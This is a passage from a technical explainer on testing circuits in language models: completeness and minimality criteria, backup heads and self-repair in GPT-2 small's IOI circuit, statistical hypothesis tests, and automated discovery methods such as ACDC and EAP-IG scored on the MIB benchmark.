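Restoring a late head also restores what earlier heads contributed to it, so the narrow margin doesn't mean that three heads are nearly the whole circuit. Asiaee also limits each recovery to between 0% and 100%, which the method requires. Two prompts with recoveries of 150% and 50% would average 100% without this limit and 75% with it, so the average doesn't show how often a circuit overshoots.

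The choice of interventions can change the score by far more than its margin of error. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping 256 of its 512 hidden units. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified and original networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different distributions of interventions.

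A tester can also look for failures without biasing the estimate by sampling suspicious interventions more often and giving their results proportionally less weight. If the target distribution would choose an intervention 1% of the time and the tester samples it 10% of the time, its result gets a weight of 0.1. In a small comparison with five repetitions, ordinary random sampling still had the lowest median number of tests, both for confirming a high score and for ruling one out.

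Each of these intervals is designed for one score that the tester chose in advance. A tester who computes a 95% interval for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads should expect up to seven intervals to miss the true value, and the most impressive result may well be one of those misses. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 144, which widens every interval.

No bound on the estimate can show that it measures the right thing. With enough runs, the intervals for the faulty adding graph and for its false explanation would both narrow around 2.0, and the false hypothesis would look better established than before. Asiaee also distinguishes between estimating a quantity and knowing that it captures the causal structure of interest. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability, lists several that activation patching requires, including that the patched components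 account for every causal route and that patching doesn't activate a dormant route. It notes that Wang and colleagues never stated the first assumption for the IOI circuit.

Controls address part of this gap. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) pairs each result with a control that uses the same site and procedure but is unrelated to the variable being tested. If the control changes the output just as much, the original result isn't evidence about that variable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* builds formal statistical tests on such comparisons.

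### A checklist for reading a score

- **Baseline.** Find the raw losses at 0% and 100%, and work out what a constant guess would score. If they are close together, small changes in loss produce large changes in the percentage.
- **Comparisons.** Compare two scores only if they share a dataset, a metric and a baseline.
- **Individual inputs.** Look for losses by input, or at least by class.
- **The intact model.** Be more suspicious of a high score if the model itself performs badly on the dataset.
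- **Real swaps.** Ask how many replacements came from a different input.
- **Surprising gains.** If a more specific hypothesis scores higher than a vaguer one, check whether drawing the replacements together removes the gain.
- **Omitted components.** Check whether the score moves when the tester restores parts that the hypothesis calls unimportant, especially any that suppress the behaviour.
- **Controls.** Look for the score of a random or irrelevant hypothesis of the same size, at the same place in the network.
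- **Selection.** Find out how many hypotheses the researchers tried, whether they scored the final one on new inputs, and whether the margin of error allows for early stopping.

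## Testing whether a circuit is complete

A circuit that leaves out a duplicate component can still be faithful, and the completeness test is meant to catch this.

### The three criteria as formulas

Wang and colleagues write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $F$ for the average logit difference. To get $F(C)$, they replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean. If $K$ is a set of heads in the circuit, $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads and $M \setminus K$ is the full model without them.

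- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of $C$.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness test measures the incompleteness score for $K$. When $K$ is empty, this score equals the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is always faithful.

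Suppose a model has two duplicate components, A and B. Ablating a component turns it off. The model's logit difference is 4 if at least one component is on and 0 if both are off. The proposed circuit contains only A.

| Removed from both | Circuit | Model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Adding B to the circuit closes the gap.

The same example shows why minimality needs a set $K$. In the circuit {A, B}, removing A changes nothing while B is on, so A looks unnecessary. If the tester removes B first, removing A takes the logit difference from 4 to 0. Removing a component that plays no part in the behaviour would not change the logit difference, whatever the tester removed first.

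Suppose the model has a third switch, D, and the circuit is {A, B}. Removing A alone or B alone leaves both the circuit and the model at 4. They differ only when the tester removes A and B together, which drops the circuit to 0 but leaves the model at 4. The tester can therefore detect a missing copy only by removing every copy the circuit contains.

### Searching for the worst subset

The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which form $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. For each subset, the tester has to run both the damaged circuit and the damaged model on the whole set of prompts. At one second per run, the full test would take more than four years, and each extra head would double the time.

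Wang and colleagues instead looked for subsets $K$ with a high incompleteness score in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads (such as all the Name Movers), and ran a greedy search, which builds $K$ one head at a time to make that score as large as possible.

The random subsets and the whole classes all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is large given that the intact model's logit difference is 3.56. Most of these sets contained heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the heads had in common.

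Unsurprisingly, ten random subsets missed this. A random subset includes each head with probability 1/2, so it includes all three Name Movers with probability 1/8. If a gap appears only when the tester removes eleven particular heads, the probability of finding it is 1/2,048. A greedy search can fail too. In the example with three switches, removing A or B alone doesn't change the score, so the score gives no basis for starting with either. The worst subset could therefore score higher than 3.09.

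For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit that left out the Negative Name Movers and the eight heads they call Backup Name Movers. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46. But it did much worse on the completeness tests that knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, because the full model kept working after knockouts that disabled the naive circuit. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly high incompleteness scores. The extra heads made the circuit more complete under typical knockouts, but apparently not under the worst ones.

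Minimality was easier to establish than completeness. For every head, the researchers found a set $K$ that gave the head an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. One such $K$ is enough to show that a head contributes, whereas showing that a circuit is complete would require checking every subset, since a single bad $K$ makes it incomplete. The 1% threshold is low (about 0.04 on the logit difference), and the researchers acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

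### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers after ablating all three Name Movers and finding that the model still did the task. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the logits. Before the ablation, four of these heads had closely resembled Name Movers, two had attended equally to both names and copied both, and two had mostly copied the repeated name. The researchers guessed that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

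*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how the work shifts between heads. The figures below are each group's direct contribution to the logit difference, before and after zero ablation of the Name Movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight Backup Name Movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

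In the best-studied circuit, removing the Name Movers reduced the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Other heads made up about 90% of the lost contribution, but the eight documented backups supplied only about half of this compensation. The rest came from the remaining 133 heads, including the Negative Name Movers, which suppress the correct name less when the Name Movers are gone.

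Ablating heads one at a time understates the combined effect of the three Name Movers and eight backups. Their separate effects on the logit difference add up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30, which still leaves about half of the original 2.57.

### Self-repair in other models

In 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found a similar effect in Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, which suggests that the backups are not peculiar to a task as narrow as IOI. When they ablated entire layers on a set of factual prompts, later layers compensated. They named this the Hydra effect in a paper of that title. They also found that some late MLP layers partly cancel the output of earlier layers.

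Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, meaning how far its output raises the logit of the correct next token, with what happens to that logit when they resample the head:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose ablating a head reduces its direct effect from 0.5 to about 0, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

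One study tested seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, on up to a million tokens each. Many late heads in every model showed self-repair on average, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Layer normalisation accounts for some of this, without any other component taking over the ablated head's role. Ablating a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits are scaled up. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. If ablating the head scales up the other contributions by 2%, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

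In one head of Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where the head mattered most, this kind of amplification occurred on about 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they describe as a rough indication. Elsewhere they give 30% as normalisation's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the number is best treated as approximate.

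**Anti-erasure** is the other mechanism they identify. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

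Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will hinder circuit discovery. A researcher only has to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit, and since a few heads matter far more than the rest, a head whose effect is partly repaired will usually still stand out. They add that repair can be complete on narrow tasks and that borderline heads may be misclassified. Repair is nearly complete on IOI, where it hides almost all of the Name Movers' effect.

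They also suggest why backup heads might exist. If each layer improves on a running guess at the next token, several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it signals that it is done. When that head is removed, a later one can do the job instead. This explanation is speculative, but it wouldn't require the model to have learned to repair itself.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A component's place in the circuit's logic affects which search can find it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. The table adds ADDER gates to the AND and OR cases that Heimersheim and Nanda use to compare noising and denoising. Let A and B be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

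| Gate | Output on clean prompt | After corrupting A alone | Output on corrupted prompt | After restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER (sums them) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising alone therefore misses the inputs to OR gates, and denoising alone misses the inputs to AND gates, but either finds the inputs to an ADDER. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that Chen and colleagues show that standard discovery methods can leave out redundant, OR-like paths, and that they combine noising with denoising to recover them.

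Backup heads change their outputs when the Name Movers are removed, so they don't behave quite like the switches in an OR gate. In the table above, the eight backups contribute 0.57 directly in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal. Restoring their clean activations in a corrupted run would therefore supply only about a third of the direct contribution they can make. Denoising should still help find such heads, but it could easily underestimate their contribution.

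### Searching for backups after removing the main heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a set $S$ of primary heads that the researcher already knows, in this case the three Name Movers. The method ablates every other head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(\text{ablating } u \text{ without } S) - E(\text{ablating } u \text{ with } S)$$

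$E$ is the size of the change in the model's output across its whole vocabulary, so computing it doesn't require the right answer. In the two-switch example, ablating B does nothing while A is on but has a large effect once A is off, so B gets a high score. An irrelevant component gets 0. With 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the search needs 283 evaluations. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of heads instead of doubling with each additional head.

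A randomly chosen documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. To check whether the damage alone produced this result, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at a similar depth. Removing the 16 closest matches gave about 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

The next step was to add the eight highest-ranked heads to the primary circuit and see whether this made it more complete. The incompleteness measure here is

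$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus S)]\,\big|$$

The score is the difference between how much ablating the Name Movers lowers the model's performance and how much it lowers the circuit's. This is a much weaker test than the original definition of completeness because it covers one subset of the circuit instead of every subset. It also compares drops in performance rather than performance levels, so a circuit that is 0.5 below the model both before and after the ablation would get a perfect score of 0.

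The researchers also removed the Name Movers together with the eight selected heads, and measured how far the resulting logit difference was from the one they got by removing the documented backups instead.

| Eight heads selected by | Documented backups among them | Incompleteness after adding them | Distance from the documented removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effect | 4 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Size of effect after removal only | 1 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
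| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The primary circuit alone scores 0.47, so the added heads roughly halve its incompleteness. The documented circuit, with all eight known backups, scores 0.30, worse than the new selection. This may be because the selection includes undocumented heads that also compensate. But the heads chosen by the simpler ranking, which skips the subtraction, give the lowest incompleteness of all, and only one of them is a documented backup. A low value of $D$ evidently doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads.

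Ranking by growth comes closest on the removal test, but its typical error of 0.99 is only 0.25 lower than that of random heads. The error is also large given that removing the documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the match as close.

A more direct experiment supports the claim that the selected heads compensate. The researchers ablated the Name Movers and held the selected heads at their activations from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the ablation. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to the documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and to random heads by 0.27, though the random figure varied a lot.

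Results from other models are less clear. In eight models of up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. Choosing the heads with a gradient-based ranking that doesn't use the damaged model did 6.9 times as much on average. The same kind of ranking did badly on IOI, so removing the primary heads before choosing the others may matter mainly when the backups are nearly inactive in the intact model.

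### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair is a response that was already present before the ablation, although the term "backup" suggests a component that stays inactive until something breaks. In their view, a later component always counteracts an earlier one in proportion to the earlier one's signal, so ablating the earlier component just reduces the counteraction. Anti-erasure would be one example.

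One test changes the earlier component's signal by degrees instead of deleting it. Each prompt is paired with another that has the opposite answer, and the component's activation is measured on a scale called the dose, λ, where +1 is the activation on the original prompt, −1 is the activation on its partner and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on its partner, a dose of 0 sets it to 4. Zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, is then a dose of −2, well beyond anything that either prompt produces. For a pair with activations of 1 and −1, zero ablation is a dose of 0, so the same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another.

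If a later component switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If it responds in proportion, the contribution should follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes at dose 0, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it depends on the earlier signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ acts as a counterweight to that signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. It lowers the margin for the right answer by 1.06 in the intact model, but by only 0.33 at dose 0. A researcher who looked only at those two points would see a repair of 0.73, although the neuron followed the same linear rule at every dose.

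Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later units (neurons and similarly small parts), 68 responded reliably to a change in those neurons, and 52 of those counteracted it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three sizes of change predicted the responses at two intermediate sizes fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the data support a smooth response but not specifically a linear one.

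They also tested IOI in GPT-2 small by changing Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the rule, all as counterweights. The strongest was 10.7, a Negative Name Mover, with a slope of −0.89, and the next strongest had a slope of −0.13.

The conflict with *Conditional Co-Ablation* is partly about wording. That paper calls the backups dormant and says they wake up, but its measurements show a gradual response. When the researchers reduced the Name Movers' output by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%. This is almost linear, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict.

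The two papers differ more clearly on head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this head as its example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when three Name Movers are deleted. Ahmad and colleagues instead shifted two Name Movers and measured total effects. They found a slope of −0.012 for head 10.6, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The head might respond only to a complete loss of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out components that truly switch on under ablation.

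Researchers also disagree about how much normalisation contributes to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth when the researchers held normalisation fixed. The type of intervention probably explains some of the difference, because deleting an activation shortens the residual stream, while replacing it with one from a closely matched prompt may not. Rushing and Nanda also concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. A proportional response could explain some of that noise if the size of the intervention varies between prompts, but ten heads and one true-or-false task are limited evidence that it explains all of it.

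A circuit still needs to include these heads. Whether a head switches on when the Name Movers are removed or was opposing them all along, the full model keeps working without the Name Movers, and a circuit that lacks that head doesn't. The dose does affect how large the gap between the model and the circuit appears. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that mean ablation of the two Name Movers typically gives a dose close to 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the normal range on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and on 8% for head 9.9. An incompleteness score based on mean ablation therefore averages over interventions of very different strengths.

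## Running the tests on circuits in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model learns from a large body of general text, so it may solve one task in several ways at once. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is probably the most heavily tested circuit in such a model, and its score varies widely between tests.

### The IOI circuit under two tests

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's 26 heads keep 87% of the model's logit difference when the output of every other head is replaced by its mean. Alexandre Variengien, who had helped find the circuit, later retested it with causal scrubbing. His hypothesis included only the paths in the circuit's diagram, with separate paths for queries, keys and values and for each token position. Every other path received its input from a prompt with the same template but different names.

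In one version, the permitted paths could pass through any MLP, because the original work had treated MLPs as black boxes. The scrubbed model's logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the intact model's. In a stricter version, heads inside the circuit could affect one another only directly, and the Name Movers' keys and values could come only from the first MLP at the positions of the two names. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the intact model's.

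The scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 percentage points in the looser version and 64 in the stricter one. Variengien used 100 samples, so the standard error of the 50% average is about 6 points, and chance can't explain the drop from 87%. If the scores were normally distributed, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on about 19% of prompts in the looser version and 37% in the stricter one. The intact model does so on 0.7%. Variengien didn't know what caused the variation, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

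He gave two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. First, resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. Second, causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selected nodes. The original test therefore let the Name Movers at the end of the prompt read the correct output of the induction heads at the second "John". Causal scrubbing blocks this connection because it isn't in the diagram. The cause of the gap isn't settled, because later re-scoring by Miller and colleagues complicates both reasons. Resampling lowered the circuit's score significantly only for nodes, and switching from nodes to edges raised the score.

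Variengien thought that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody has a short description of them. The result lowered his opinion of the explanation but did not make him seriously doubt the paper's claims.

A successful prediction about new prompts also supports the broad account. If the model selects the name that isn't repeated, adding a sentence that repeats the right name should cause more errors. When the researchers added such a sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admitted that they could have found these prompts without the circuit.

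### Built-in and discovered circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) applied the same tests to six circuits. Two were in Tracr models, whose circuits are known. One of these computes the proportion of "x" and the other reverses a sequence. Researchers had discovered the remaining four in trained models: the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, the docstring circuit and the greater-than circuit. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should choose a later year.

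Three tests check for an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance was 0.1, so the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** When the tester knocks out the circuit, what remains should carry no information about the task. Its scores should therefore be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
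- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing one of their edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
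| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit passes each test if no violation shows up in the data, so it could also pass because there was too little data. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real violation. The failures are therefore firmer evidence than the passes. The results also differ by type of model. The compiled circuits pass every test, the two circuits from small trained transformers pass at least one, and the two from GPT-2 small pass none.

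The GPT-2 circuits do much better when compared with random circuits. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, but this test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a behaviour depends on 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time, so nearly every random circuit would lack an edge the behaviour needs.

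Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. For IOI and greater-than, however, corrupting the whole model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. This can happen if the remaining components make the right answer less likely. Suppose the circuit contributes 4 to the logit difference and the rest contributes −1, for a total of 3. Removing only the circuit leaves −1, a drop of 4, while removing everything leaves 0, a drop of 3. The anomaly appeared when the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt but not when they were zeros. The researchers concluded that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

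The minimality failures were large. The researchers could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without much loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, which they attribute to complications such as the Negative Name Movers. They conclude that the published circuits are far from random but don't meet the ideal, and that pruning could bring some of them closer to it.

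### Parentheses in language models

Redwood Research's parenthesis checker had only six attention heads and learned only that task, yet the detailed explanation of it recovered just 72% of the loss. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studies parentheses in seven pretrained models, from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to CodeLlama-7b (7 billion). These models have to close the parentheses in a line of code rather than classify a string. After `print(str(str(123`, for example, the model should produce ")))", which is a single token in all seven models.

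All the models were perfect when the line needed one or two closing parentheses, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four. To find out why, Rai and colleagues converted each component's activation directly into logits and checked which of the four possible tokens it favoured. They counted a component as accurate on a version of the task if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time.

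Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate on exactly one of the four versions, six on two, none on three and one on all four. Among its neurons, 852 were accurate on one version and six on two. The components that were accurate on only one version may not be computing much. For example, a head that always favours ")))" is right on every prompt that needs three parentheses and wrong on all the others.

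Head 30.0, the only one accurate on all four versions, was right almost 100% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the whole model. But the head's test was easier, because it only had to rank the right token above three alternatives, while the model had to rank it above its entire vocabulary. Still, the head attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is open, which is a sensible attention pattern for this task.

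Most components promoted the right token along with wrong ones. One CodeLlama neuron promotes ")" when its activation is negative and both ")))" and "))))" when its activation is positive. Its activation averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that need four, so it helps in both cases. Other components have to distinguish three parentheses from four, because this neuron can't.

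To test whether other components were outweighing the reliable ones, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on prompts that need three or four parentheses. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads had the same effect. These experiments show what the heads can do when amplified, not necessarily how much they contribute in the intact model. The prompts were synthetic, and the method covers only components that act directly on the logits.

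A hypothesis that gives each part one role has trouble with a model like this. Suppose three components each favour the right token on 70% of prompts and the model goes with the majority. The hypothesis is that each of them computes the right number of parentheses, so causal scrubbing can take each activation from a different prompt with the same answer. The majority is then right in

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

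of scrubbed runs. If all three components fail on the same prompts, the intact model is right only 70% of the time, and scrubbing improves it. If no two ever fail on the same prompt, the intact model is always right, and scrubbing costs it 22 points. The same false description of the components can thus score above or below 100%, depending on how their errors coincide. To be accurate, the hypothesis would have to specify when each component fails and which failures occur together, perhaps for hundreds of components.

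### Counting paths and edges

Size makes exhaustive testing impossible long before the mechanisms become this untidy. In GPT-2 small, the signal passes 24 blocks in sequence, an attention block and an MLP block in each layer. Each block doubles the number of paths, since a path can also bypass it, which gives

$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

paths. If the tester splits each attention block into its 12 heads, a path has 13 options there instead of two, and the total becomes $(13 \times 2)^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$. Distinguishing queries, keys and values raises it to about $3 \times 10^{22}$, still without splitting by token position. A tester can run a hypothesis that lists a few important paths and treats the others together, but can't search through all the paths for the right list.

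There are far fewer edges than paths, because many paths share each edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting those into queries, keys and values separately. At one second per run, a researcher could test each edge once in about nine hours. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama2-7b, has about 1.6 million edges, and each run takes longer. Testing edges one at a time also doesn't show the effects of combinations of edges.

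### Searching automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, a search method that starts with the full graph and tests one edge at a time. If patching an edge changes the output by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently, and the edges left at the end form the circuit. The researcher chooses the threshold, and different thresholds give circuits of different sizes.

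ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals in place, so it accounts for some combinations, but the result depends on the order of testing. If two components are duplicates, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

Attribution patching saves time by estimating the effects instead of measuring them. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

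$$\text{effect} \approx \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}$$

where $a_u$ is the sender's activation and the last term is the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric $m$ changes with the receiver's input. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, are enough to score every edge. This version is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

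The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate from the clean activation to the corrupted one. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to 2 and then stays at 2. If the activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric from 2 to 1. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the EAP estimate is zero.

A variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients") averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five points at 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6, the gradient is 1 at the lowest and 0 at the others. The average is therefore 0.2, which gives an estimate of −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, compared with a true effect of −1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as its default.

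Both versions score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact, but the remaining edges operate under different conditions once the researcher patches everything outside the chosen circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the activations then no longer follow the route along which EAP-IG averaged its gradients, and that the resulting errors are hard to control or quantify. The search also yields only a list of edges, with no hypothesis about what feature each component computes, so a person must still supply one for causal scrubbing and interchange interventions.

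Researchers often judge these methods by how well they recover published circuits. By this standard, *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns how much of each component to keep, beat the earlier methods on IOI but did worse than ACDC on greater-than. As Shi and colleagues point out, such comparisons treat the published circuits as correct. If half the edges in the greater-than circuit are unnecessary, a method can score lower for correctly leaving them out.

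### Scores on the MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark avoids this by scoring circuits on faithfulness instead of agreement with earlier work. Mueller and colleagues included IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA), and school science questions from the ARC dataset. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, each on the tasks it does reasonably well.

A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 100%. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

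$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is best. The table shows some CMD scores, including later ones from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC (hard set), Llama-3.1 8B |
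|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (averaged over inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Dropping unstable edges (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths (2025) | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

EAP-IG was the best method on average in the original benchmark, which didn't include ACDC. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that using fewer prompts, because the method is so slow, may have hurt its results, and that measuring edges one at a time is a poor guide to the effect of removing many together.

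In the 2025 competition, three teams submitted eight methods. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another recalculated the EAP-IG scores on different samples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths and did well on GPT-2 but much worse on Qwen. CMD had little room left to improve on IOI, and the gains on harder tasks were uneven.

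Small circuits have almost no weight in the CMD, because sizes below 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range. A CMD of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that a tiny circuit explains nearly everything. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would still be only 0.034. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the edges is about 1,600, too many for anyone to assign a role to each. Similarly, the CMD of 0.22 on hard science questions is compatible with circuits that recover nothing until they contain more than 10% of the edges, which is on the order of 100,000 edges in a model the size of Llama.

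Results at a fixed, small circuit size can look very different. Makou and colleagues compared the methods on their copying task, giving EAP-IG as many edges as ACDC had kept. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits retained 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's retained 2–15%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to retain as much accuracy as ACDC.

CPR has a different weakness. A circuit raises the score if it prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, where matching the model exactly would give 1, and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. Presumably the circuits were chosen to include the most helpful edges for CPR and the most influential edges of either sign for CMD. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPRs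 of only 0.95 to 1.00 for EAP-IG on IOI and a grammar task, with CMDs of 0.01 to 0.05, which is what a single set of circuits would give.

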